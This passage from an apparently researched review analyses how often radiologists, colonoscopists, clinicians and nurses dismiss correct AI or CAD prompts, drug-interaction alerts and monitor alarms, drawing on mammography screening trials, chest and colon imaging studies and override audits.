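| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

Arbitrators were very good at recognising the cancers that readers had found in 2016, and they spared 2,307 healthy women a recall. But they could not distinguish women whose cancers were found later from healthy women, and they overruled AI flags on both groups about equally often.

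One reason is that many of the flags were right about the woman but wrong about the place. The location of the cancer was known for 84 of the 93 women:

| Position of the AI's boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| On the cancer and nowhere else | 24 |
| On the cancer and also elsewhere | 20 |
| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only on other tissue | 36 |

The 36 women in the last row had no correct prompt to dismiss. This problem was not limited to the overruled cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a larger study of the same system, found that the AI marked the exact lesion in only 58% of the interval cancers and 53% of the next-round cancers it flagged.

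That leaves 48 women for whom arbitrators dismissed at least one correct prompt. The original screening found at most 13 of these women's cancers, so at least 35 had cancers found later. Warren and colleagues report that the AI correctly marked 16% of interval cancers and 15% of next-round cancers, or about 57 altogether. The arbitrators therefore dismissed at least about 60% of the correct prompts on cancers that the programme had not originally detected. This is close to the 66% and 71% from the early CAD studies, despite far better software and a panel of two instead of a single reader. The comparison is only approximate, because nobody recorded which of these cancers the arbitrators would have recalled without the AI's prompts.

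#### False boxes and earlier mammograms

Warren and colleagues suggest that false boxes may have led arbitrators to distrust the AI. The 93 women whose AI flags were overruled had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for all women in the study. However, any woman the AI flagged without marking her cancer must have had at least one false box, and the 36 such women account for much of the difference. False boxes could have contributed to the decision for the 20 women who had both correct and false boxes, but not for the 24 whose only boxes were on the cancer.

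Earlier mammograms probably mattered more. About 75% of the overruled women had one, compared with roughly half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arrangement. Arbitrators could dismiss a marked area because it had not changed since an earlier mammogram, but the AI did not compare the images with earlier ones. In Aberdeen, lack of change was the most common reason for dismissing a flag.

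Comparing mammograms over time seems to help readers avoid needless recalls. In the larger study of Google's system, the AI recalled 7.1% of women attending for the first time, who had no earlier mammogram, while the first reader recalled 11.8%. Among women who had been screened before, the AI recalled more than the readers did. But some cancers grow so slowly that they look much the same three years apart, and an arbitrator who treats a lack of change as proof that a finding is harmless will dismiss correct prompts on them.

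How often this happened is less clear. Among women with cancer whose AI flags were overruled and who had earlier images, arbitrators said those images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of cases. They said the same in 60% of all arbitrations under the AI arrangement where earlier images were available, so the overruled cancers were not very unusual.

Of the 21 arbitrators who completed a survey afterwards, 15 "somewhat trusted" the AI's information, 5 trusted it more than that and 1 did not trust it at all. Twelve thought it unreliable because it marked too many calcifications, and 12 thought it unreliable in cases with earlier images. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment of 87% of the women with cancer whose flags were overruled, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated with AI. Readers who disagree with a flag will be dissatisfied with it, so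 this dissatisfaction is not independent evidence of distrust.

#### The price of accepting more flags

Arbitrators overruled 2,400 AI flags, 93 (3.9%) for women with cancer and 2,307 for women without. Only 48 of the flags, or 2.0% of the total, were for women with cancer who were known to have a prompt in the right place. This 2.0% equals the illustrative threshold for a worthwhile recall. Accepting every flag would have led to about 25 needless recalls for each woman with cancer and raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%.

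Recalling a woman would not always have led to a diagnosis, either, as the Swiss audit by Subelack and colleagues showed.

Adding AI also increased the number of cases sent to arbitration, by 22% at the London centre that reviewed every recall and by 142% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements. More than 90% of the cases the pairs judged involved women without cancer. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that AI lowered recall rates in some programmes and raised them in others, and attributed this to the threshold and how programmes settle disagreements, rather than to the algorithm.

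### Undervalued flags or barely visible cancers

Two explanations fit most of these results. Panels may give too little weight to a flag because it came from software, or they may weigh it properly and miss mainly cancers that were barely visible on the mammogram. Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge both, writing that the mammograms flagged only by AI might contain "image signs that are less obvious for a radiologist".

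There is good evidence that many later cancers are nearly invisible at screening. Subelack and colleagues report that radiologists found no abnormality on 82 of 119 earlier screening mammograms, even though they knew all the women had developed interval cancers. In the Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues, which used layered images, radiologists classed 19 of 46 interval cancers as truly negative and only 8 as clearly missed. The London arbitrators' treatment of flags from human readers also supports this, as does the Hungarian clinics' failure to find more cancers per flag when they recalled more women.

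The main evidence that radiologists undervalue AI flags comes from Stockholm, where a second radiologist's agreement made recall much more likely than the AI's agreement did, although a far higher proportion of the women had cancer when the AI agreed. A difference between average and borderline cases could explain this pattern, but it would have to be large. The Strasbourg experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, in which second readers dismissed correct findings only when they came from the AI, leaves a similar doubt about whether radiologists undervalue AI flags.

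Both explanations can be true, and the London data allow a rough estimate of the benefit of accepting more correct prompts. If 10 in 16 of the 48 London women with a correct prompt had signs that might have justified a recall, as in the study by Moshina and colleagues, arbitrators could reasonably have recalled about 30 more women with cancer. Sensitivity would have risen from 49% to about 53%. This gain would be worthwhile, but it is less than a third of what accepting all 93 overruled flags would seem to achieve. The proportion comes from a small study that used a different kind of mammogram, so the estimate could easily be off by half.

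Researchers could separate the explanations by showing panels identical marks and varying only whether they are labelled as a radiologist's or the AI's. The AIMS data allow an easier test, because experts had graded each cancer as very subtle, subtle or obvious. If arbitrators overruled AI flags on obvious cancers more often than human flags on equally obvious ones, visibility could not explain the difference.

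Warren and colleagues propose several changes to help arbitrators recognise correct flags. The software could compare current and earlier mammograms, name the type of lesion it has found and show its confidence in each area it marks. Readers could also learn the outcomes of cases they had dismissed. Scores alone are unlikely to be enough, since the Stockholm panel could see a score for every marked spot and still recalled only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone. Another proposal is to send women with very high scores straight to further tests, without arbitration. This would recall some women whose flags panels now dismiss, but panels could no longer prevent recalls based on false flags.

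A panel that sees nothing wrong on a flagged mammogram could also offer a more sensitive test, so that the decision no longer depends on what people can see in the X-ray. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a trial among women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI rated at high risk of breast cancer. The rate of "early detection failure", the trial's term, was more than five times lower among those who had an additional MRI. A high risk rating differs from a mark on a suspected tumour, so the trial does not show how many of the cancers whose flags were overruled in Stockholm or London would have been found by MRI.

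## Dismissed correct marks in chest, colon and other imaging

Readers also dismiss correct marks on chest and bowel images, but some of these images let them check a mark much more thoroughly than a mammogram does. A chest X-ray flattens ribs, blood vessels and lung tissue into one picture, so a small tumour can be as hard to judge as one in a dense breast. A CT scan shows the body in thin slices, so a radiologist who doubts a mark can follow the spot from one slice to the next. If readers dismiss correct marks mainly because the spots are hard to judge, they should dismiss fewer on CT. The dismissal rate should instead rise with the number of false marks if those are the main cause.

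### Chest X-rays

The closest equivalent of the Chicago mammography test is a Dutch study, *Computer-aided Detection of Lung Cancer on Chest Radiographs* (De Hoop, De Boo and colleagues, 2010). It used X-rays of current and former heavy smokers in a lung-screening trial. CT had found 49 lung cancers in 46 of them, and another 65 had no sizeable nodules (small round growths that may be cancerous or harmless). The study excluded any cancer that an expert could not see on the X-ray even with the CT scan alongside.

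Two radiologists and four residents training in radiology recorded what they saw on each X-ray, then viewed the software's marks. The software had correctly marked 30 of the 49 cancers, with an average of 2.4 false marks per X-ray. The six readers had initially missed a marked cancer 59 times, and in 47 of those cases (80%) they rejected the correct mark. Those 47 rejections were 26% of the 180 correct marks they saw.

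In the Dutch test, the radiologists rejected 11 of their 12 correct marks on missed cancers, and the residents rejected 36 of 47. Less experienced readers also ignored fewer correct prompts in Chicago. But the radiologists in the Dutch test had already found most of the marked cancers, so the ones they missed were probably harder. At least one dismissed mark was on a recognisable tumour, which both radiologists found without the software but none of the four residents reported even after seeing the mark.

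These readers did act on some of the software's marks, accepting 12 correct ones and 54 false ones. At 2.4 false marks per X-ray across 111 X-rays, the six readers had about 1,600 chances to accept a false mark. They accepted roughly 3% of the false marks and 20% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well enough to gain much.

The six readers also withdrew 117 of their own findings because the software had not marked them. Of these, 106 were false alarms and 11 were cancers, which nearly cancelled the 12 detections the readers had gained from the marks. De Hoop and colleagues recalculated the results as if readers could only add findings. The residents' sensitivity then rose from 49% to 55% and the radiologists' from 63% to 64%, but both groups raised more false alarms than they had without the software.

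### Visibility and feedback

Two later studies by an overlapping group in Amsterdam used a different program and looked for nodules of 5 to 15 mm, some of them harmless. In the first, *Computer-aided Detection of Small Pulmonary Nodules in Chest Radiographs* (De Boo, Uffmann and colleagues, 2011), six readers examined X-rays of 113 patients, 59 of whom had nodules, and dismissed 94 of 282 correct marks (33%). They read each X-ray with and without the marks at least six weeks apart, so the study does not give a separate dismissal rate for nodules they missed unaided.

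| Correct marks in De Boo and colleagues | Dismissed | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules of high or moderate visibility | 21 | 12% |
| Nodules of low or very low visibility | 73 | 68% |
| 10 mm or larger | 42 | 23% |
| Smaller than 10 mm | 52 | 51% |

Experience appeared to have the opposite effect here. The three residents dismissed 36% of the correct marks and the three radiologists 30%. But these rates include marks on nodules the readers had already found unaided, and the radiologists had found more of those. They could therefore have been just as reluctant as the residents to act on a mark they disagreed with.

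The second Amsterdam study tested whether readers would accept more correct marks if they learned whether their decisions were right, which screening radiologists seldom find out. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, five residents and one radiologist read 140 X-rays, 56 of which showed a single nodule, in four batches. After each batch, a researcher reviewed every case with the reader, showing them any nodule, which marks were correct and how they had responded.

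The readers dismissed 16 correct marks in the first two batches and 16 in the last two. This is evidence that a little feedback would not solve the problem, although four batches of 35 X-rays are only a short course of training. Visibility again mattered greatly. The software marked all 17 of the most visible nodules, and no reader dismissed any of those marks. It marked only two of the nine least visible nodules, and the readers dismissed those marks 9 of the 12 times they saw them.

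Readers dismissed 32 of the 192 correct marks (17%), the lowest overall rate of the three X-ray studies. They probably dismissed about 80% of the correct marks on nodules they had missed unaided, assuming that they had missed all 32 of the dismissed nodules. When readers could only add findings, the marks raised sensitivity by 4 percentage points in the first half and 1 point in the second, or about eight extra detections. Eight accepted marks and 32 dismissed ones give a dismissal rate of 80%, or between 73% and 86% allowing for rounding in the published percentages.

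### Missed lung cancers that only software re-examined

Other researchers have run software on old X-rays to see how many missed cancers it would mark, without showing the marks to any reader.

White, Flukinger and colleagues (2009) found in *Use of a Computer-aided Detection System to Detect Missed Lung Cancer* that a detection program marked the cancer in 46 of 89 patients (52%). The program's maker partly funded the study. Li, Engelmann and colleagues (2008) found in *Lung Cancers Missed on Chest Radiographs* that a program from the same company marked 12 of 34 cancers. On CT, four programs each detected at least 56% of 50 cancers that radiologists had missed on an earlier scan, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

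If radiologists accepted only 20% of correct marks, as in the Dutch test, they would accept the marks for about nine of the 46 patients with a marked cancer, and for two or three of the 12. These estimates may be too low, because the Dutch readers knew they were looking for cancer, whereas doctors often order chest X-rays for other reasons. A radiologist checking for pneumonia can easily overlook a nodule that they would recognise at once if it were marked. In the 2008 study, two radiologists judged that 10 of the 12 marked cancers would probably have led to follow-up if someone had noticed them. The true gain could therefore be well above two or three patients, but about 10 is the most one could expect.

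### Lung nodules on CT

At Stanford University, three radiologists with particular expertise in CT searched 20 chest scans for nodules and then reviewed a list of the software's candidates. AuntMinnie's *Study reveals radiologists odd interactions with lung CAD* (2007) reports that the researchers removed from the list anything a radiologist had already found. Every correct mark on the list therefore showed a nodule missed in the unaided search, so the result can be compared with the 80% for chest X-rays.

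The radiologists rejected 24 of 61 correct marks (39%) and 2,267 of 2,283 false ones (more than 99%). False marks outnumbered correct ones by at least twelve to one, yet the radiologists accepted most of the correct ones. The share of nodules they found rose from 53% to 69% with the software.

Two of the three radiologists rejected more than half of the correct marks they saw, while the third rejected far fewer and gained the most. That radiologist also raised the most false alarms and spent the least time on each scan.

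Almost half of the rejected nodules were close to 3 mm across, the smallest size that counted in the study. *Characteristics of True Positive (TP) Lung Nodules Detected by Computer-aided Detection (CAD)* (Yi, Olsen and colleagues, 2007), an abstract on what appear to be the same scans, covers 89 marked nodules that at least one radiologist had missed. All three radiologists accepted 49 of them, and each of the other 40 was rejected by at least one. The rejected nodules averaged 3.8 mm and the accepted ones 4.7 mm. All eleven nodules with blurred edges and all eight that were not solid were among the rejected.

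In lung screening, a radiologist can agree that a mark is on a real nodule and still dismiss it, because guidelines advise against acting on the smallest nodules. Dismissing a mark on a 3 mm nodule usually does the patient no harm, since very few nodules of that size are cancer.

*The role of computer-assisted radiographer reporting in lung cancer screening programmes* (Hall, Ruparel and colleagues, 2022) describes a British study in which two radiographers, whose usual job is to take the scans, reported them with the help of detection software. Of 716 scans, 158 (22%) showed a nodule that needed follow-up. The team later reviewed 40 nodules that one or both radiographers had failed to report. The software had marked 20 of them, and each radiographer had dismissed 15 of those 20 marks.

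Of the 30 dismissals, 9 were because the radiographer measured the nodule as too small and 13 because it looked harmless. The team could not establish a reason for the other 8. Three of the 30 dismissed marks were on nodules that proved to be cancer.

The resulting rate of 75% is much too high as an estimate for all correct marks, because the review included a nodule only if at least one radiographer had failed to report it. Each radiographer had reported more than 100 of the scans that needed follow-up, and the review did not count the correct marks on those scans.

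### Polyps on CT scans of the colon

CT colonography, or virtual colonoscopy, is a CT scan of the inflated bowel. Radiologists use it to look for polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall that can become cancer. They view either the slices or a computer-generated video that moves through the bowel.

Charlotte Robinson and colleagues in London studied polyps that radiologists had dismissed after software marked them correctly. According to AuntMinnie's *Study reveals lesions most likely to be dismissed by VC CAD* (2010), they took 111 marked polyps of at least 6 mm from three earlier studies with 25 readers in total. Of these polyps, 86 were missed by at least one reader working unaided. For 36 of the 86 (42%), no additional reader identified the polyp after seeing the mark.

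This way of counting probably understates how often individual readers dismissed a mark. If five readers missed a polyp and one of them then accepted the mark, the polyp counted as a success even though the other four dismissed it.

Size had the opposite effect in the colon from its effect in the lung. Of the 36 polyps that no additional reader detected with CAD, 11 were irregular and at least 10 mm across, compared with only 3 of the 50 that at least one more reader detected. Three of ten readers missed a 26 mm irregular polyp both before and after seeing the mark. Readers find most large polyps without CAD, so the large ones they miss probably do not look like polyps. The mark would then point to something the reader had already mistaken for bowel wall or stool.

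The software made about seven false marks per patient, but their number had no significant effect on whether a correct mark gained a reader.

*CAD-associated Reader Error in CT Colonography* describes a larger test with 19 readers and 64 polyps that the software marked correctly. On average, the readers reported 47.7% of these polyps without the marks and 54.0% with them. They therefore failed to report 46% of the polyps even with the marks, only about an eighth fewer than without them.

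| Difficulty, as rated by two experts | Reported without marks | Reported with marks | Not reported despite a correct mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (16 polyps) | 86% | 90% | 10% |
| Moderate (28) | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Hard (20) | 14% | 22% | 78% |

The marks did not help with eight polyps that resembled a thickened fold of the bowel. Readers reported 23% of them without marks and 20% with marks. Size thresholds were also a problem, as in the lung. The study required readers to report polyps of 6 mm or more, and one polyp measured 4.1 mm on one view and 6.1 mm on a better one. Fourteen of the 19 readers reported it without marks, and 13 reported it with marks.

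Radiologists who miss a polyp have usually looked at it, at least in fly-through videos, whereas readers who miss a cancer in mammography often have not. In *Small polyps at endoluminal CT colonography are often seen but ignored*, Plumb, Fanshawe and colleagues tracked the eyes of 42 radiologists as they watched 30 videos that each showed a polyp, half of them with software marks. In 97% of the misses, the radiologist had looked at the polyp. If looking counts as finding, almost none of the misses were search errors that the marks could correct. The radiologists made these mistakes quickly, with or without marks.

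Marks can still improve detection overall. *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) compared 10 radiologists new to CT colonography with 16 experienced ones. When marks were on screen from the start, the new readers found 24% of all polyps instead of 15%, and the experienced readers found 34% instead of 30%. The experienced readers found 38% when the marks appeared only after their own search. Showing marks after the search also reduced misses overall in Kunar's mammogram experiments. The colonography figures include polyps that CAD did not mark, so they do not give a dismissal rate.

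### Live colonoscopy and emergency scans

In an ordinary colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and watches the live video. Detection software draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, but the box disappears when the camera moves on, sometimes after only a moment. A colonoscopist can dismiss a box just by not stopping, whereas a radiologist has to decide about a mark on a stored image before signing the report.

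A colonoscopist who stops can check the box far better than a radiologist can, by washing the spot, looking at it from another angle, or removing the tissue and sending it to a laboratory. But if the doctor leaves the tissue in place, nobody learns whether the box was correct. To count such dismissals, researchers would need to examine the same bowel twice or have experts review the recordings.

Even false boxes are hard to count. Hsieh, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy*, note that definitions vary, and that one common definition counts every false activation, however few video frames it lasts. Under that definition, a flicker that the doctor barely notices counts the same as a box that stays on screen for several seconds. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Advanced computer-aided detection system exhibits no more false positives than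 experienced endoscopists*, compared software and doctors on still images, which avoids this problem but removes the time pressure.

According to Hsieh and colleagues, randomised trials found that doctors find adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer, in significantly more patients when they use the software. Doctors therefore probably act on at least some correct boxes around polyps they would otherwise have missed. As in the MASAI mammography trial, the overall gain does not measure how many other correct boxes they dismissed.

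*An AI deep learning algorithm for detecting pulmonary nodules on ultra-low-dose CT* shows roughly how many marks radiologists would have to check in emergency imaging. Researchers ran AI on 870 emergency chest scans that radiologists had already reported. The AI made 1,862 marks, and expert readers judged that 104 of them, about 1 in 18, were on nodules needing follow-up. It made about two false marks per scan. The radiologists on duty had reported 59 nodules, of which 18 needed follow-up.

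### How well false marks explain the rates

The table omits live colonoscopy and emergency imaging because the studies of false boxes and unseen marks do not give the number of correct marks dismissed. The 26% and the feedback study's second rate are calculated from the published figures.

| Images and study | Correct marks dismissed | Out of | False marks per examination | Patients with disease |
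|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, de Hoop and colleagues | 80% | 59 marks on cancers the reader had missed | 2.4 | 41% |
| The same readers | 26% | All 180 correct marks | 2.4 | 41% |
| Chest X-rays, De Boo and colleagues | 33% | All 282 correct marks | 1.7 | 52% |
| Chest X-rays with feedback | 17% | All 192 correct marks | 1.9 | 40% |
| The same readers | About 80% | About 40 marks on nodules the reader had missed | 1.9 | 40% |
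| Chest CT, Stanford | 39% | 61 marks on nodules the reader had missed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Screening CT, Hall and colleagues | 75% | 40 decisions on marked nodules that at least one radiographer did not report | Unknown | 22% |
| CT colonography, Robinson's polyps | 42% | 86 marked polyps, dismissed only if no further reader accepted the mark | About 7 | Unknown |
| CT colonography, 19 readers | 46% | All correct marks, on 64 polyps | Unknown | Unknown |

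Readers of chest X-rays dismissed about 80% of correct marks on lesions they had missed, slightly more than the 66% to 71% in the two mammography tests. They saw about the same number of false marks, and disease was more common in their test sets, at 40% to 52%. The higher prevalence was therefore not enough to make readers accept the marks. However, it was so far above the prevalence in ordinary practice that these studies provide little evidence about what happens when disease is rare.

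The two Amsterdam studies used the same software and had nearly the same number of false marks, but readers dismissed 33% of the correct marks in the first study and 17% in the second. Part of the gap comes from how visible the nodules were. In the first study, 38% of the correct marks were on nodules that were hard to see, compared with about 25% in the second. With the second study's mix of nodules and the same dismissal rate at each level of visibility, the first study's overall rate would have been about 26%. Different readers, the feedback sessions or chance could explain the rest.

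CT provides the best evidence that false marks alone don't explain why readers dismiss correct ones. The Stanford radiologists accepted 61% of the correct marks and 0.7% of the false ones on CT, while the Dutch readers accepted 20% and about 3% on chest X-rays. More trust in the software would have raised both rates, so the Stanford radiologists were better at telling correct marks from false ones. This is what one would expect if CT slices make it easier to see whether a white spot is a nodule or a blood vessel in cross-section. The alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues support this, since people ignored fewer alarms when they could check them.

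The comparison is limited because it involves only three radiologists at Stanford and six readers in the Netherlands, the two groups used different software, and one study used nodules and the other proven cancers. None of these studies varied the number of false marks on the same images, as Zheng did with mammograms, so fewer false marks might still have led readers to accept more correct ones on either kind of image. But the colon results suggest that this would help only to a point, because a polyp that looks like a fold of bowel will still look like a fold when there are no other marks on the scan.

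## Overridden alerts outside imaging

Electronic health records also show clinicians alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's recorded allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function. If a rule matches, the software shows an alert before the order goes through. The doctor can accept the alert by changing or cancelling the order, or override it by signing the order anyway, sometimes after picking a reason from a list. Other alerts come from a statistical model that estimates the patient's risk of a disease, and prompt the clinician to examine the patient or order a test.

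Overriding an alert is much like dismissing a prompt on an image, but it is harder to find out whether the alert was correct. While a biopsy can show that a marked spot was cancer, there is no comparable test for whether a doctor should have changed a prescription, because many patients take a risky combination of drugs without harm, and some need it despite the risk. Researchers ask reviewers, usually pharmacists and doctors, to read the patient's record and judge whether each override was appropriate.

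### Why an override rate is not enough

Researchers who examined 157,483 alerts from outpatient prescribing found that clinicians had overridden 52.6% of them. They then judged a sample of 600 overrides. Two types of alert had almost the same override rate but very different results:

| Outpatient alerts | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
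| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Clinicians overrode most of the alerts in two studies of medication warnings, but the share of appropriate overrides differed widely. Slight, Beeler, Seger and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 150,000 drug-allergy warnings, of which clinicians overrode 81% in hospital and 77% in outpatient clinics. Reviewers judged more than 96% of those overrides appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) report that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and that only 29.4% of the overrides reviewed were appropriate.

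The share of overrides that were inappropriate can also mislead when overrides are rare. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, reviewers judged 85.7% of overrides of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients to be inappropriate. But clinicians had overridden only about 2% of those alerts, so they wrongly dismissed very few. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review by Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), examined both how often clinicians overrode alerts and whether they were right to.

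A clinician's stated reason for overriding an alert does not reliably show whether the override was appropriate. In the Boston units, the most common reason was "will monitor", which does not show whether anyone monitored the patient. When clinicians at another institution gave "inaccurate warning" as their reason, reviewers found that 40 of 48 allergy overrides were appropriate, but none of 15 drug-interaction overrides were.

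### Accurate alerts lost per 1,000

In the calculation below, an alert is accurate if the clinician should have acted on it. The number lost is then:

accurate alerts lost = alerts fired × override rate × share of overrides that were inappropriate

Suppose software issues 1,000 alerts with a PPV of 15%, so 150 are accurate. Clinicians override 900 alerts (90%), and reviewers judge 10% of those overrides inappropriate, so clinicians have dismissed 90 accurate alerts. Of the 100 alerts they acted on, 60 were accurate and 40 could have been ignored.

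The clinicians were right in 90% of these overrides, but they still overrode 60% of the accurate alerts. Reviewing only the overrides would make their performance look much better than it was.

The large medication studies do not report a PPV, but they give a minimum for the share of accurate alerts that clinicians overrode, assuming every accepted alert was accurate. The inpatient column comes from three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital.

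| Per 1,000 alerts | Invented example | Outpatients | Inpatients | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 900 | 526 | 733 | 885 |
| Share of overrides judged inappropriate | 10% | 47% | 40% | 18% |
| Accurate alerts lost | 90 | 247 | 293 | 163 |
| Accurate alerts accepted | 60 | At most 474 | At most 267 | At most 115 |
| Share of accurate alerts lost | 60% | At least 34% | At least 52% | At least 59% |

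Intensive care had the lowest share of inappropriate overrides but the highest minimum loss, because clinicians there accepted so few alerts. These figures depend on the reviewed overrides being typical. The intensive care sample was not random, because the researchers selected alert types for their frequency and potential for harm.

To measure the loss directly, reviewers would have to judge the accepted alerts as well. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) used this kind of design in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, assessing both the alerts and what physicians did about them.

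### Harm after inappropriate overrides

The Boston team also checked whether patients were injured. Clinicians gave the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides, and 56 of these patients' records showed a possible or definite injury from it. The rate was 16.5 injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of injury were about six times as high when the override was inappropriate.

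One patient died a few days after their heart stopped. A clinician had overridden an alert about adding trazodone to a drug that the patient took at home. The patient's heart already took abnormally long to reset between beats, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm, and the patient was also receiving a third drug, quetiapine, for agitation. Reviewers judged that the override was possibly related to the death.

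The sixfold figure probably overstates the harm that overriding causes. In 52 of the 56 cases the injury was only possible, and most of the serious ones were a slow electrical reset of the heart, seen on an electrocardiogram (ECG). The reviewers also used each patient's earlier ECG to decide whether an override was appropriate. Patients whose hearts were already slow to reset were therefore more likely to have an override classed as inappropriate and to show the same abnormality later, whatever the new drug did.

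If all the figures count the same patients, the published rates also imply that about 13 of the 56 injuries followed inappropriate overrides and the other 43 or so followed overrides that reviewers considered reasonable.

### Accurate alerts that change nothing

A correct prompt on a mammogram is nearly always relevant, because the radiologist is already checking the image for signs of cancer. A medication alert interrupts someone doing something else, and it may be correct without affecting the decision. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, assessed whether the content of alerts at a German hospital was appropriate and, separately, whether the alerts were relevant to the patient.

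The Boston overrides include several alerts that met the rule but missed the point:

- Acetaminophen (paracetamol) accounted for 99 of the 248 overrides in which the drug definitely matched a recorded allergy. In 89 of these, the record listed an allergy to acetaminophen combined with another drug, such as oxycodone, so the other drug may have been the cause.
- Of the 170 overridden alerts about acute kidney injury, 88 concerned patients whose kidneys were already recovering.
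- When a doctor replaced one blood thinner with another, the software still counted the old one as active and warned about taking both.

Until 2015, the hospital used its own record system, with alerts that staff had refined over the years. It lost those refinements when it moved to a commercial system, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

Many alerts also give clinicians information they already have. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts for patients with a gene variant that slows the breakdown of some common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 4% when the patient had not. A doctor whose patient has taken the drug for years without trouble has evidence the alert does not use, although past tolerance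 does not rule out later harm.

Whether clinicians dismiss an alert can also depend on when it appears and who receives it. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and getting an alert about resuscitation status, which was "not a priority" at that moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert about unverified home medications that reached doctors before pharmacists had finished their part of the check. The clinicians who dismissed these alerts may have had no objection to their content.

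Hospitals can make an alert harder to override. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), the review system intercepted the prescription after 96.9% of mandatory alerts, 54.2% of warnings and 1.0% of reminders. Some of this difference is due to the types of problem the hospital assigned to each level. A mandatory alert works only if it is nearly always right, because clinicians cannot correct its mistakes.

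### More alerts, fewer accepted

Clinicians use "alert fatigue" for at least two problems. Too many uninformative alerts may leave them without the time or attention to pick out the useful ones, or an alert may lose its effect as people get used to it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both ideas using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

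The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits, so a heavy workload alone does not seem to explain overrides.

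If the first relationship were causal, adding reminders would reduce the number that clinicians act on. A clinician who gets 3.2 reminders per visit and accepts 19.4% of them acts on 0.62 per visit. With one more reminder and a 30% lower acceptance rate, the clinician would act on 0.57.

However, low acceptance may cause the repeats rather than result from them. If a clinician ignores a reminder to vaccinate a patient, the reminder can appear again at the next visit, so clinicians who seldom act on reminders would receive more of them. Sicker patients also trigger more reminders and leave clinicians less time for each. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses but could not measure time pressure or interruptions.

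Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians became used to particular alerts. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season may already have been vaccinated elsewhere. The painkiller alerts fit this finding, since clinicians overrode 40% of them in both 2020 and 2024. However, Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

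Removing poor alerts should help clinicians, but a lower override rate afterwards does not show that they have become more responsive. In another study cited by Ancker and colleagues, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had received 1,000 alerts and accepted 70. If the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would still accept 70 of the remaining 500, and the override rate would fall to 86% without any change in their behaviour.

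Screening out trivial alerts does not guarantee that clinicians accept the rest. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from a system that researchers had already screened this way, and clinicians still overrode 60% of them. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of the overrides appropriate, but the sample came only from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

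### Nurses and bedside alarms

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours to see how quickly they responded to these alarms (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*).

Most alarms, even accurate ones, did not require action. In the intensive care unit, 75.6% of alarms about the patient's condition were technically correct, but only 12.9% required a clinician to act. For heart-rate alarms, the figures were 95.4% and 1.0%. On the general ward, 38.9% of all alarms were correct and 1.0% required action.

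The team then timed responses to potentially serious alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. The table shows the time within which nurses had responded to half of these alarms and to 90% of them.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, 90% | Ward, half | Ward, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
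| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
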